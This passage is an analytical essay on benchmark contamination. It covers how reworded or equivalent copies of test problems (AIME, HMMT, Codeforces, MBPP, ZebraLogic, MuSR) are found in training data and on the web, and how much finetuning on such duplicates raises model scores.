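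A score of 74 still leaves many duplicates far down the list or off it. Some apparent errors may be correct, because the answer key contains only duplicates that contestants noticed and mentioned on a forum. Ranking an unnoticed duplicate first therefore lowers the score. The training data has the same limitation, so the model gets more practice with repetition that people find easy to spot. The retriever always returns its ten best results, even for a problem that has no predecessor, so somebody still has to decide whether any of them is a duplicate.

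### Adding a model judge

In 2023, Yang's team proposed using a language model to make that decision, and most later searches follow the same plan. For each test question, the program retrieves the k training items with the highest embedding similarity. It then gives each pair to a strong model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, with instructions to answer "True" if the training item is a reworded copy and "False" if it is not. The program outputs a list of the pairs marked "True".

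On the MMLU pairs described above, the method had F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.99 for both English and Chinese copies. The team ran a similar test with HumanEval, using solutions rewritten in Python or translated into C and JavaScript. The judge scored at least 0.974 in all three languages, while the better of two embedding models scored 0.938 for Python and 0.774 for C.

The search for shared 10-grams scored zero on every kind of copy in both tests, largely because of how the copies were made. The team had a language model reword each question repeatedly until a detection method such as n-gram overlap no longer flagged it. The zeros confirm that such copies are easy to make but don't show how common they are. The test design may also have inflated the judge's scores. The pairs that were not copies were random, so few of them can have been hard to tell from copies, and the judge received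 every pair directly. In a real search it receives only the pairs that the embedding model retrieves.

This makes the choice of k important. Yang and colleagues set k to 1 in at least two of their searches, so the judge saw only the nearest training item. That seems too few for contest problems. In Spiesberger's search of Olmo 3's data, the nearest item was a duplicate for 28% of the Codeforces problems, but about three quarters had a duplicate among the nearest 100.

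For each benchmark problem, Spiesberger's team showed a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, 100 candidates from each of five training datasets. For Codeforces, this reduced the number of pairs from 160 billion to 234,000. The team instructed the judge to ignore any code and compare only the tasks for MBPP, but for Codeforces it had to strip away the story and identify the key insight needed to solve each problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then reviewed the pairs that Flash had accepted.

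To check the first judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs in which both items stated the same task. It was less reliable when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 7 of 23 such pairs from Codeforces and 16.5% from MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any type of non-duplicate pair. Because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly accepted, the team regards its duplicate counts as lower bounds.

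That conclusion is less secure for Codeforces than it sounds, because duplicates are so rare on the short list. The team confirmed 1,150 pairs, about one in 200 of those listed. If the two models together had wrongly accepted just one listed pair in 400, about half of the confirmed pairs would be false. A sample of 190 is much too small to measure such a low error rate. The true rate may well be lower, since the second review was meant to remove false matches and the printed examples are mostly convincing. But anyone who uses a judge on a long list of mostly unrelated pairs needs to check many of the accepted pairs by hand.

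Cost is the other obstacle, so the team used the judge's labels to train two smaller models that classify pairs more cheaply. On pairs outside the training data, about 97% of those the small models flagged were duplicates according to the judge. They found 84% of the duplicates the judge had identified for Codeforces and 89% for MBPP. Because they were trained on the judge's labels, they will have learned its mistakes too.

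### What published filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues used a list of confirmed duplicates to test decontamination, the removal of training items that match test questions. They reproduced several developers' published procedures, added some standard methods, and counted how many of the confirmed pairs each would have removed.

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared string of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
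| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (J of at least 0.8) with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detection of copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings (cosine of at least 0.8) | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the Codeforces pairs (125 of 1,150) and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. Filters based on wording predictably miss the many pairs that share only an algorithm, but these filters also missed easier cases. In the team's breakdown by form, 15.3% of the Codeforces pairs were nearly word-for-word restatements. Even if all 125 removed pairs were in this group, more than a quarter of the group would remain.

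These percentages probably understate what the filters achieve on raw web text, because the Olmo team had already removed obvious copies of some test questions with its own filter before releasing the data. The test shows how little a second pass with similar methods would add. This matters to readers of a model's documentation that says the developer removed all 13-gram matches, because their concern is the duplicates that remain after such a filter.

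### Recognising a shared algorithm

The judge's task is hardest when two problems have different stories but the same solution. *AlgoSimBench* (Li and Mooney, 2025) tests this skill with questions built from 1,317 contest problems that experts had labelled with precise techniques. The 2026 version has 402 multiple-choice questions. Each presents one problem and asks which of four others has the most similar algorithm. The right answer has exactly the same labels as the given problem, and the three wrong answers have none of them.

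The questions are difficult because of their wording. For the right answer, Li and Mooney picked the problem with the same labels whose text is least like the given problem, and for the wrong answers they picked problems whose text is very like it. In their example, the given problem is about friends who live along a line and may each move one house to the left or right, and the solver must find the smallest and largest possible number of occupied houses. One wrong answer is also about friends on a straight road, who want to meet at one point as soon as possible. The right answer is about cats who change the colours on ribbons. Both it and the given problem can be solved with a greedy method, which takes the best available step each time, whereas the meeting problem needs a numerical search.

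Twelve language models averaged 45.1% when they read the problem statements and chose an answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest at 65.9%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 63.7%, while GPT-4o scored 41.5%. Having the models summarise the problems first, to remove the stories, did not help, and the average fell to 44.2%.

Having the models try to solve the problems first did help. A model writes an attempted solution to the given problem and to each option, then compares the attempts instead of the problem statements. The average score rose to 54.8% with solutions described in English and 53.4% with programs. With correct solutions by human experts, it was 59.7%. o3-mini scored higher when comparing its own programs (75.1%) than when comparing the experts' solutions (72.6%).

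The attempts did not have to be correct to be useful. GPT-4o-mini solved fewer than 20% of the problems, yet its matching score rose from 35.6% to 42.5% when it compared its own programs. A failed program can still use the right kind of algorithm, which is enough for the comparison. How hard a problem was for human contestants made no clear difference to how often the models matched it correctly. The type of algorithm mattered more. The models were good at recognising shortest-path problems and worse with techniques that appear in many different settings, such as some kinds of dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller cases.

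Searching the problem statements by similarity alone did worse than chance. Seven embedding models and a keyword search got between 6.7% and 21.6% right, because Li and Mooney had used an embedding model to choose wrong answers that look more similar than the right one. An ordinary collection would not be so consistently misleading. Keyword search got 52.2% right when applied instead to the English solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so much of the information that is hard to find in the statements is available in plain words once a model has tried the problem.

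All twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would very likely do better. The questions also ask for looser matches than near-duplicates. Somebody who has solved the problem about friends and houses would still have to work out the one about ribbons, so a model could do badly on this test and still recognise AIME Problem 1 in its Quora version. But the results do suggest a way to improve the search: have a model solve every problem in an archive once, index the solutions, and look up new problems by their solutions. This is practical for the ten thousand or so problems on Codeforces, but not for 350 million pieces of training text, at least at present prices.

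### Sending a research agent to the web

All these methods need a collection to search. Developers have their own training data, and programming contests have large public archives, but there is no complete archive of mathematics questions from forums and old exam papers. Balunovic's group had to search the open web for matches.

A research agent can automate this kind of search. It is a language model that writes search engine queries, reads the pages it finds, and chooses what to try next. The user gives it the test question, preferably with a solution, and asks for older pages with an equivalent problem, along with their addresses, their dates, and an explanation of how the solutions correspond. Unlike a fixed index, an agent can restate the question before it searches. For AIME Problem 1, it could search for b + 7 and 9b + 7, and then try n in place of b. It compares each page it opens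 with the test question, much as a model judge would.

Search engines often ignore mathematical symbols, so a query for n + 3 and n² + 27 may become little more than a search for the numbers 3 and 27. Within hours of a contest, copies of the questions and discussions of the answers also push older pages down the search results. The agent must reject everything that appeared after the contest, but many pages carry no reliable date, and a forum may have edited or moved an old post. The search works best before the contest paper becomes public, but only the organisers can run it then.

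A person can easily verify a match by reading both problems and following the two solutions, but a failed search is much harder to interpret. The older problem may be in a printed book, on a page that has disappeared, or behind a login, and a developer may have collected it anyway. The agent may also have given up too soon or searched for the wrong words. Running it several times and recording its queries would give some idea of how thorough it was. It would be more informative to give the agent a small set of new questions that are known to have older versions online and count how many of those versions it finds.

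## How often new problems repeat old ones

Published studies have found that anywhere from none to all of a benchmark's questions repeat older ones. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as a match and where they looked.

| Test questions | Material searched | Method | Questions with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Open web | Research agent | 8 of 30 |
| HMMT 2025 | Open web | Research agent | 1 of 30 |
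| Codeforces problems | Olmo 3 training data | Embeddings, then two model judges | 355 of 468 |
| MBPP exercises | Olmo 3 training data | Embeddings, then two model judges | 257 of 257 |
| ZebraLogic puzzles | Olmo 3 training data | Ten nearest texts, exact copies only | at least 495 of 1,000 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | Olmo 3 training data | Reading the nearest texts | 0 of 250 |

Balunovic and colleagues ran the two web searches, and Spiesberger and colleagues ran the other four. HMMT is a high-school contest organised by students at Harvard and MIT. Only the AIME and HMMT problems were chosen because they were new, so those two rows give the most direct evidence of what a date filter lets through.

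### The AIME and HMMT problems of 2025

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, raised the question the day after the first AIME paper. Small models had done better than he expected, so he asked OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, to search the web for similar problems. It found the Quora version of Problem 1. Balunovic and colleagues, who credit him with finding the older versions of Problems 3 and 5, used the same agent to search for all 60 problems from the two contests. They list nine that exist online "in a similar form".

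| Problem | Place in its paper | Older question, going by its web address |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 1 | Paper I, 1st | Bases b in which b + 7 divides 9b + 7 |
| AIME 3 | Paper I, 3rd | Combinations of "incremental numbers" for a number |
| AIME 5 | Paper I, 5th | Five-digit numbers using each of the digits 1 to 5 once |
| AIME 6 | Paper I, 6th | Isosceles trapezoid with an inscribed circle |
| AIME 10 | Paper I, 10th | Ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 9 in a 3 × 9 grid |
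| AIME 17 | Paper II, 2nd | When n + 3 divides n² + 27 |
| AIME 22 | Paper II, 7th | Counting sets with the same least common multiple |
| AIME 25 | Paper II, 10th | Combinatorics with three adjacent objects |
| HMMT 15 | – | Longest path along the edges of a 3 × 3 grid |

Six of the eight AIME matches are on Mathematics Stack Exchange. The group gives no posting dates, but the site numbers its questions in order. Judging by the numbers in their URLs, all six were probably posted well before 2025.

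The matches vary in how similar they are, but the list does not include a rating of similarity. Problem 1 is a near-duplicate of its Quora version, while Problem 17 only shares a standard technique with its match. Problem 6 falls in between. In it, a circle of radius 3 lies inside an isosceles trapezoid (two parallel sides and two equal slanting sides) and touches all four sides. The trapezoid's area is 72, and the task is to find r² + s², where r and s are the lengths of the parallel sides.

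The height equals the diameter of the circle, 6. The area is half the height times r + s, so r + s = 24. When a circle touches all four sides of a quadrilateral, the two pairs of opposite sides have the same total length. The slanting sides therefore also add up to 24, and each is 12. The older question, on the tutoring site Wyzant, gives a radius of 10 and an area of 510 and asks for the length of AD. If AD is a slanting side, the same steps are enough: the height is 20, the parallel sides add up to 51, and AD is 25.5. The AIME problem needs one more step. By Pythagoras, ((r − s)/2)² = 12² − 6² = 108, so (r − s)² = 432, and

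r² + s² = ((r + s)² + (r − s)²)/2 = (576 + 432)/2 = 504

This pair would not count as a repeat under the rule Spiesberger's team used, because the older question covers only part of the newer one. But someone who had learned the older solution would have most of what they needed to solve the newer one.

The match for Problem 5 is probably looser. The AIME problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. Most of the work is in testing for divisibility by 11, which means checking whether the sum of every second digit and the sum of the remaining digits differ by a multiple of 11. The older question's address is cut off before it gives the condition on the five-digit numbers. That condition is very unlikely to be divisibility by 22, because the answer would be zero. The digits 1 to 5 add up to 15, and any two of them add up to between 3 and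 9, so the two sums differ by an odd number no greater than 9, which is never a multiple of 11. The older question most likely tests a different divisor, so the two problems share only the general setting.

Problem 10 may be a much closer match. The task is to count the ways to fill a 3 × 9 grid with the digits 1 to 9 under the rules of Sudoku, and the older question's title fits that description.

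Balunovic and colleagues point out that the matches tend to be among the easier problems. AIME problems get harder through each exam, and none of the eight matches is among the last five problems of either exam. If the matches had fallen at random among the 30 problems, the chance of this would have been only 2%. Easy problems are more likely to match older ones by coincidence, but they are also easier to describe in a search query, so the agent may have missed more matches for the hard ones.

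### What 30 problems can tell us about the rate

A sample of 30 is small. Suppose that each problem these committees write has the same chance r of resembling something already online. A 95% Wilson interval contains every value of r that is reasonably compatible with the observed share p of n problems, meaning that the two differ by no more than 1.96 standard errors:

|p − r| ≤ 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n)

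For the AIME, p is 8/30 (27%), and solving for r gives an interval of 14% to 44%. For HMMT, p is 1/30 (3%), and the interval is 1% to 17%.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which problems the committees wrote that year. They don't account for older versions the agent missed, which would raise the rate, or for loose matches, which would lower it if only near-duplicates counted. The second effect could be large. If a strict grader kept three of the eight AIME matches, the estimate would fall to 10%, with an interval from 3% to 26%.

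The gap between the two contests is only weak evidence of a real difference. If the nine matches had fallen at random among the 60 problems, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would have happened less than 3% of the time. However, more people looked for older versions of the AIME problems. Without the two matches credited to Papailiopoulos, the split is six to one, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 10% of the time. A real difference would not be surprising, since HMMT is the harder contest and older versions seem to be rarer among hard problems.

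### Complaints about repeated programming problems

Programming contests have a longer record of repetition, found in forum complaints. Deng and colleagues drew their 700 or so duplicate pairs from these complaints and charted the number of discussions of duplicates by year. The count rises from two or three a year in the mid-2010s to 285 at the end of the chart, more than tripling from 89 within the last few years.

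Deng's team takes this as a sign that duplicates are becoming more common. That may well be right. Contest sites publish thousands of new problems a year, so each new problem has more predecessors to collide with than the last. But the number of discussions depends on several things at once:

discussions per year = N × r × q × m

Here N is the number of new problems, r is the duplication rate (the share of new problems that repeat an older one), q is the chance that somebody notices a repeat and posts about it, and m is the average number of discussions that each noticed repeat sets off. If the sites published 30% more problems, contestants noticed 80% more of the repeats, and each noticed repeat set off 40% more discussions, the number of discussions would rise by a factor of 3.3 even if r stayed the same.

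There are good reasons to think q has gone up. With more contestants, more people might remember an old problem, and free tools for finding similar contest problems appeared during the same years. People also report duplicates more readily once duplicates become a familiar complaint.

Dividing the number of verified pairs by the size of an archive doesn't give a rate either. The team's collection has about 42,200 contest problems, and 700 is 1.7% of that. But the 700 are pairs rather than problems, and some problems belong to groups of three or more. The forums also belong to only two sites, while the collection draws on twelve sources. Most importantly, the 700 include only repeats that somebody noticed. Deng and colleagues expect that many more are undiscovered, especially on smaller platforms where fewer people share what they notice.

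Estimating r would require a random sample of new problems, including ones nobody complained about, and a search for predecessors of each. The 700 pairs are still evidence that new problems regularly repeat old ones, even on sites whose users dislike repetition.

### Duplicates in the Olmo 3 training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the pretraining data of Olmo 3, which is most of the text the model learned from. Searching this data is more relevant to the model's score than searching the web. The data has a main collection of about six terabytes and a smaller one of higher-quality text. The team sampled 1% of each, keeping each source's share of the total the same, and left out long documents.

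The search covered all of the post-training data, the much smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining to turn a model into an assistant. Olmo 3's contain about two million prompts with example answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's good answers to practice tasks.

The two model judges checked 500 candidate texts per question. They confirmed at least one semantic duplicate for about 355 of the 468 Codeforces problems (75.9%) and for all 257 MBPP exercises. An appendix gives 77.5% for Codeforces, apparently from an earlier count.

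The search also covered two non-programming benchmarks. ZebraLogic consists of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid showing, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. The team found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, and of at least 70% of those with grids of 4 × 4 or larger, all in the reinforcement learning data. This is surprising because the Olmo developers list ZebraLogic among their own tests. For the murder mysteries in MuSR, the nearest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40, and the team read them and found no duplicates or similar problems.

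The share of repeated questions varies widely between benchmarks, even within one model's data. It is highest for beginners' exercises, which thousands of people have written independently, and lowest for long stories that a program generated.

### How much judge errors could matter

A Codeforces problem enters the 75.9% if the judges accept even one of its 500 candidate texts. If they wrongly accept a fraction e of the non-duplicates, and the errors are independent, the chance that a problem with no real duplicate still gets one is

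1 − (1 − e)⁵⁰⁰

The chance of a false duplicate grows quickly with the number of candidates. At an error rate of 5.5%, the highest in the team's comparison with hand-labelled pairs, checking a new problem against just 100 candidates would produce at least one false duplicate more than 99% of the time.

That rate comes from MBPP pairs in which the training item solves only part of the test exercise. In the Codeforces comparison, the judge accepted one of 23 such pairs and none of the 23 pairs with no overlap. The second result is encouraging but weak evidence, since a judge with a 12% error rate would make no errors on 23 pairs about one time in 20.

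The results give a tighter limit. The two judges together accepted only 0.49% of the Codeforces candidates, so even if every accepted pair were a mistake, the combined error rate could not be much higher than that. The rate for Codeforces therefore cannot be 5.5%.

But a rate well below 0.49% would still matter. If t is the true share of problems with a duplicate on their candidate lists, and the judges find all of these, the share of problems left with no confirmed pair is (1 − t)(1 − e)⁵⁰⁰. The observed value is 24.1%, so one can solve for t:

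| Non-duplicates wrongly accepted | False pairs expected | Problems without a duplicate that get one anyway | True share t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 585 | 71% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 234 | 39% | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 | 5% | 75% |

The hand-labelled sample is too small to show which row is nearest the truth. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. A judge that misunderstands a problem may accept several wrong texts for it, so the false pairs would be concentrated on fewer problems. The confirmed pairs do cluster. If all 1,150 had been spread at random across the 468 problems, about 91% of the problems would have at least one, compared with the 76% that the team found. But genuine duplicates would cluster too, since some problems are more standard than others.

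Someone who knows competitive programming could settle this with little work by reading the most convincing pair for each of the 355 problems and counting how many are real repeats.

Most of the 100% result for MBPP must be real, although it looks more vulnerable to judging errors. The first judge accepted 4.5% of the hand-labelled MBPP pairs that had nothing in common, which across 500 candidates would mean more than 20 false duplicates per exercise before the second review. But when Spiesberger's team looked only at the nearest text, 90% of the exercises already had a duplicate. Even if that means the nearest text in each of the five datasets, an error rate of 5.5% would produce a false duplicate for only about a quarter of the exercises. Real duplicates are also plausible for tasks such as picking the even numbers out of a list.

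The corresponding figure for Codeforces is 28%. Calculating it involved far fewer chances for error than calculating the 75.9%, although the nearest texts are also the most likely to fool a judge.

The number of duplicates per exercise is much less certain than whether an exercise has any. The team sampled texts from the 0.1% most similar to each MBPP exercise, found that about 40% were duplicates, and concluded that roughly 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given exercise. Among the 350 million texts in the search, that would be 140,000 per exercise. Yet in an appendix, the team estimates tens to one hundred per exercise across all the data. The 4 in 10,000 rate may hold for the small post-training sets, where the top 0.1% can be fewer than 200 texts, but it can hardly apply to the web text.

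### Why the count may be too low

Other features of the search have the opposite effect and make it miss duplicates. The largest is that it covers only a 1% sample of the pretraining data. If a Codeforces problem had ten duplicates in the full data, there would be a 90% chance that none were in the sample. It would need 69 duplicates for an even chance that at least one was. The search is therefore unlikely to find a problem's duplicates unless there are many of them.

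The length of the candidate lists also limits the count. The share of Codeforces problems with a duplicate was still rising as the team extended the lists from the nearest text to the nearest 100, so longer lists would presumably have raised it further. The team also dropped texts shorter than 50 tokens or longer than 2,048. The special cases that the first judge missed lower the count further.

Spiesberger and colleagues expect other developers' data to contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's. The largest models train on far more text; Meta used 30 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 4 runs. Many developers also now have language models rephrase existing text to make more training data, which deliberately creates reworded copies. The Olmo pretraining data contain relatively little of this rephrased text. The team warns against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since its developers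 are among the few who publish their data.

The 1% sample could have missed many duplicates, and a good share of the ones the team confirmed could be judge errors, so it is hard to say whether 75.9% is too high or too low. I would treat it only as a rough indication that duplicates of contest problems are common in training data.

### Whether the Codeforces problems were new

The Olmo result has a more basic limitation as a measure of how often new problems repeat old ones. The Olmo developers' data contain reworded copies of some of the Codeforces test problems, so at least those problems were already public when the developers assembled the data.

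In one test problem, Tina has a square grid of 0s and 1s and wants to shrink it by a factor of k. The matching training item has the same character, grid and limit of 1,000 rows. In another test problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Alice may choose only a cake tastier than any she has eaten so far. The training item keeps the names, the cakes and the limit of 5,000. Nobody would arrive at all these details independently, so somebody, or more likely a language model, rewrote the published problems to make training examples.

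A date filter would have excluded these problems for Olmo 3, because they were available before its training data were complete. It would also have excluded all of MBPP, which came out in 2021. The results for both benchmarks therefore show how much of a public test ends up reworded in training data, not how often problems that pass a date filter repeat older ones.

The results by difficulty also suggest that many of the Codeforces duplicates are rewritten copies. The share of Codeforces problems with a duplicate hardly changed with difficulty rating, whereas the AIME matches were mostly for easier problems. Two people are less likely to invent the same hard problem than the same easy one, but a program that rewrites published problems can process both equally well.

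Restatements, paraphrases and translations make up 27% of the 1,150 confirmed pairs, or about 312. If each of these copies was the only duplicate of a different problem, removing them would leave 43 of the 355 problems still with a duplicate, or 9% of the 468. If every problem with a copy also had a duplicate of another kind, the share would stay at 76%. Some of the remaining pairs are not independent of the test either. For example, the training item that matches the easy cake problem is plainly a rewrite of the hard version from the same contest.

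Turning this into a rate for new problems would require keeping only the training items written before the test problem appeared. The developers' records may show when the reworded contest problems were made and from what, and many web pages carry a date. Because the Olmo data are public, someone outside the team could try this, starting with the pairs that share an algorithm but have different stories, since those are the most likely to include problems that people invented independently.

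## How equivalent problems raise a model's score

Controlling a model's exposure to equivalent problems tests whether they raise its score more directly than finding them in its training data, which does not show that the model gained anything from them. In some experiments, researchers finetune a trained model (train it further) on equivalents of some test questions and compare its scores before and after. In others, the older problem appears only during the test, in a search result or in the prompt.

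### Training on reworded test questions

Yang and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2023. They reworded every question in three benchmarks and finetuned small models from Meta on the reworded versions. One GSM8K question is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three of them, but the numbers and the answer, $18 a day, are the same.

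| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 82.0% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, a far more capable model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. The MMLU figures are for copies with both the question and the answer options reworded. When the team reworded only the questions, the scores rose further, to 88.5% and 89.9%.

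Training on translations also raised scores, though by less. After training on Chinese versions of the MMLU questions and options, the two models scored 74.3% and 80.9% on the English originals. Training on HumanEval solutions translated into C raised the CodeLlama scores by only about 12 points, compared with 35 and 45 points for solutions reworded in Python. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) extends the result to models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o wrote three paraphrases of each question, and training on the one that shared the fewest five-word runs with the original still raised scores on the original questions.

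These experiments show that a reworded copy can be almost as useful to a model as the question itself. They are little help in estimating how much one old forum post would add, because every test question had a copy and, on MMLU, the models went through the copies 16 times. Without any uncopied questions for comparison, we also can't tell whether the models had learned particular answers or had become better at the subject.

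Yang's team raises this problem with two GSM8K questions, one from the test and one from the part intended for training. Emil is 19. When he turns 24, he will be half his dad's age and twice his brother's, and the question asks for the sum of the dad's and brother's ages now. The other question replaces Emil with Diane, who is 16 and will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's when she turns 30. If the person is a years old now and b at the later date, the other two will then be 2b and b/2. Taking off b − a years for each gives the sum of their ages now:

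2b + b/2 − 2(b − a) = b/2 + 2a

For Emil the sum is 12 + 38 = 50, and for Diane it is 15 + 32 = 47. Yang's team suspects that a model trained on such pairs tends to memorise the solution and may do badly on anything outside the pattern. Testing this requires some questions that had no copy in the training data.

### Copying only half of the questions

In their finetuning study of such questions, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark at random into a "seen" half and an "unseen" half. They finetuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of the seen half, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. For each benchmark, they also used a control, a second test of a similar ability with no duplicates in the finetuning data. If the score rises on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalization.

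Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote a worked solution for each training question. The finetuning used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers.

The team made duplicates differently for each benchmark. A MuSR murder mystery starts as a tree of facts about two suspects. A program turns the tree into a long story, and the solver has to name the murderer. The closest duplicates kept the tree but had a new story. The next closest changed one branch, a suspicious fact that does not affect the outcome. The most distant changed every branch about the innocent suspect, including the means, motive and opportunity, but kept the answer. For ZebraLogic, the team shuffled the clues, reworded them or replaced whole categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, Claude reworded each task and wrote new Python solutions, which the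 team checked by running them.

| Benchmark and training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no finetuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: new story, same facts | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MuSR: one branch changed | 85.7% | 86.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: innocent suspect's branches changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic: no finetuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
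| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: reworded | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic: shuffled, categories replaced | 36.0% | 36.8% | 50.7% |
| ZebraLogic: shuffled, reworded | 38.0% | 36.0% | 49.4% |
| ZebraLogic: all three changes | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| MBPP: no finetuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: reworded tasks, new solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

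The controls were TrueDetective (another set of mysteries) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

On MuSR, the unseen half gained 20 to 22 points, as much as the seen half, so a mystery's own duplicate helped no more than duplicates of other mysteries. The model seems to have learned how to solve this kind of story, perhaps by checking each suspect's means, motive and opportunity. This is a problem for date filters because a new contest paper is like the unseen half. Reworded copies of earlier papers could raise scores on it even if none of its own questions had an equivalent anywhere.

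Part of the gain probably comes from the worked solutions. Olmo 3 reached 86 to 87% on these mysteries with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6%, but only 81 to 83% with solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%. Both times it scored slightly below the model that wrote the solutions. Someone who posts an old contest problem online may explain it much less well than Claude does, or not at all.

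The results were quite different on ZebraLogic, where exact copies helped but semantic duplicates made almost no difference. Combining all three changes lowered the model's score by more than 8 points on each half. The team tentatively suggests that the changes made both the puzzles and Claude's solutions look too different from the test.

Olmo 3's developers had also already trained it on exact copies of about half the puzzles, so the half treated as unseen was not really unseen. The model's published scores rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the final training stage, whose data contained the copies, and Spiesberger's team thinks the copies are the likely cause. However, the scores rose more in the preceding stage, from 18% to 28.4%, when the data contained no copies, so training can evidently improve them by several points even without copies.

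On MBPP, exact copies raised the score on the seen half by 17 points and on the unseen half by only 2, which looks like memorisation. The reworded tasks raised the seen half by 9 points and the unseen half by 7, but they also raised the control by nearly 12, so these gains are not shallow generalisation. A likely reason for them is that the new solutions taught the model Python well. The team had asked Claude for different approaches to each task, with a comment above every line of code. The 7-point gain is also uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 3.4 points, so if the two errors are independent, the gain is only about one and a half times its standard error.

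### Whether similar text is enough

The team also finetuned Olmo 3 on the training texts whose embeddings were closest to the test questions, leaving out duplicates. These texts did not help much, which suggests that a shared topic alone does not explain the gains from duplicates. On MuSR, the model scored 66.0% before finetuning, 68.6% after finetuning on texts from one dataset, and 65.3% with texts from another. On MBPP it rose from 46.4% to 48.8%, and on ZebraLogic it fell to 22.9%.

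This comparison is weaker than it looks for MuSR, because nothing in the searched data resembled the mysteries. The result shows that loosely related text does not produce a 20-point gain, but any new mystery from the same program still might, as the equal scores on the two halves suggest. For MBPP the similar texts were in fact similar, but the duplicates did only 4.8 points better than those texts on the unseen half, about one standard error of the difference.

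Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the control benchmarks also have weaknesses. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and practice with logic puzzles is unlikely to help much with those. An unchanged score on either benchmark is therefore only weak evidence that the model had learned nothing useful beyond the puzzles.

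### A smaller dose

In these experiments the model trained on little except duplicates, so the team then mixed duplicates into ordinary material to get closer to real training. They started from the base models Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, which had only been pretrained. The clean run used 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's post-training data. The contaminated run replaced 500 of these (5%) with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. A third run used four exact copies of each mystery instead.

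The scores on the 125 unseen mysteries after ten passes through the data were as follows.

| Model | Before | Clean run | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points over the clean run, a statistically significant difference for all three models. Gains on the seen half were somewhat larger, between 13 and 17 points. After training on exact copies, the two Qwen models got 99% and 100% of the seen mysteries right, far above their scores on the unseen ones. With semantic duplicates, the gap between the halves was only 3 to 7 points, so somebody comparing them would have little reason to suspect contamination.

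The result for Olmo 3 is the least secure. After five passes, the contaminated run was no better than the clean one on unseen mysteries (56.5% against 57.4%). The gap opened later, and more than half of it arose because the clean run dropped from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated run ended only 5 points above the clean run's earlier score. The Qwen models don't have this problem, since their clean runs kept improving and their contaminated runs were already ahead after five passes.

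With two suspects, a guess is right half the time. The base models started at or near that level, and the clean Olmo 3 run never got far from it. A model that can't yet do a task can improve a lot from 500 worked examples. Current leading models are far larger and have had far more training, so the same examples might help them much less.

The duplicate rate is also less realistic than the team intended. They estimated it for MBPP rather than MuSR, and used the higher of two estimates, which is about 1,400 times the lower one. Only the small post-training datasets could plausibly contain duplicates at that rate.

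### Finding the answer during the test

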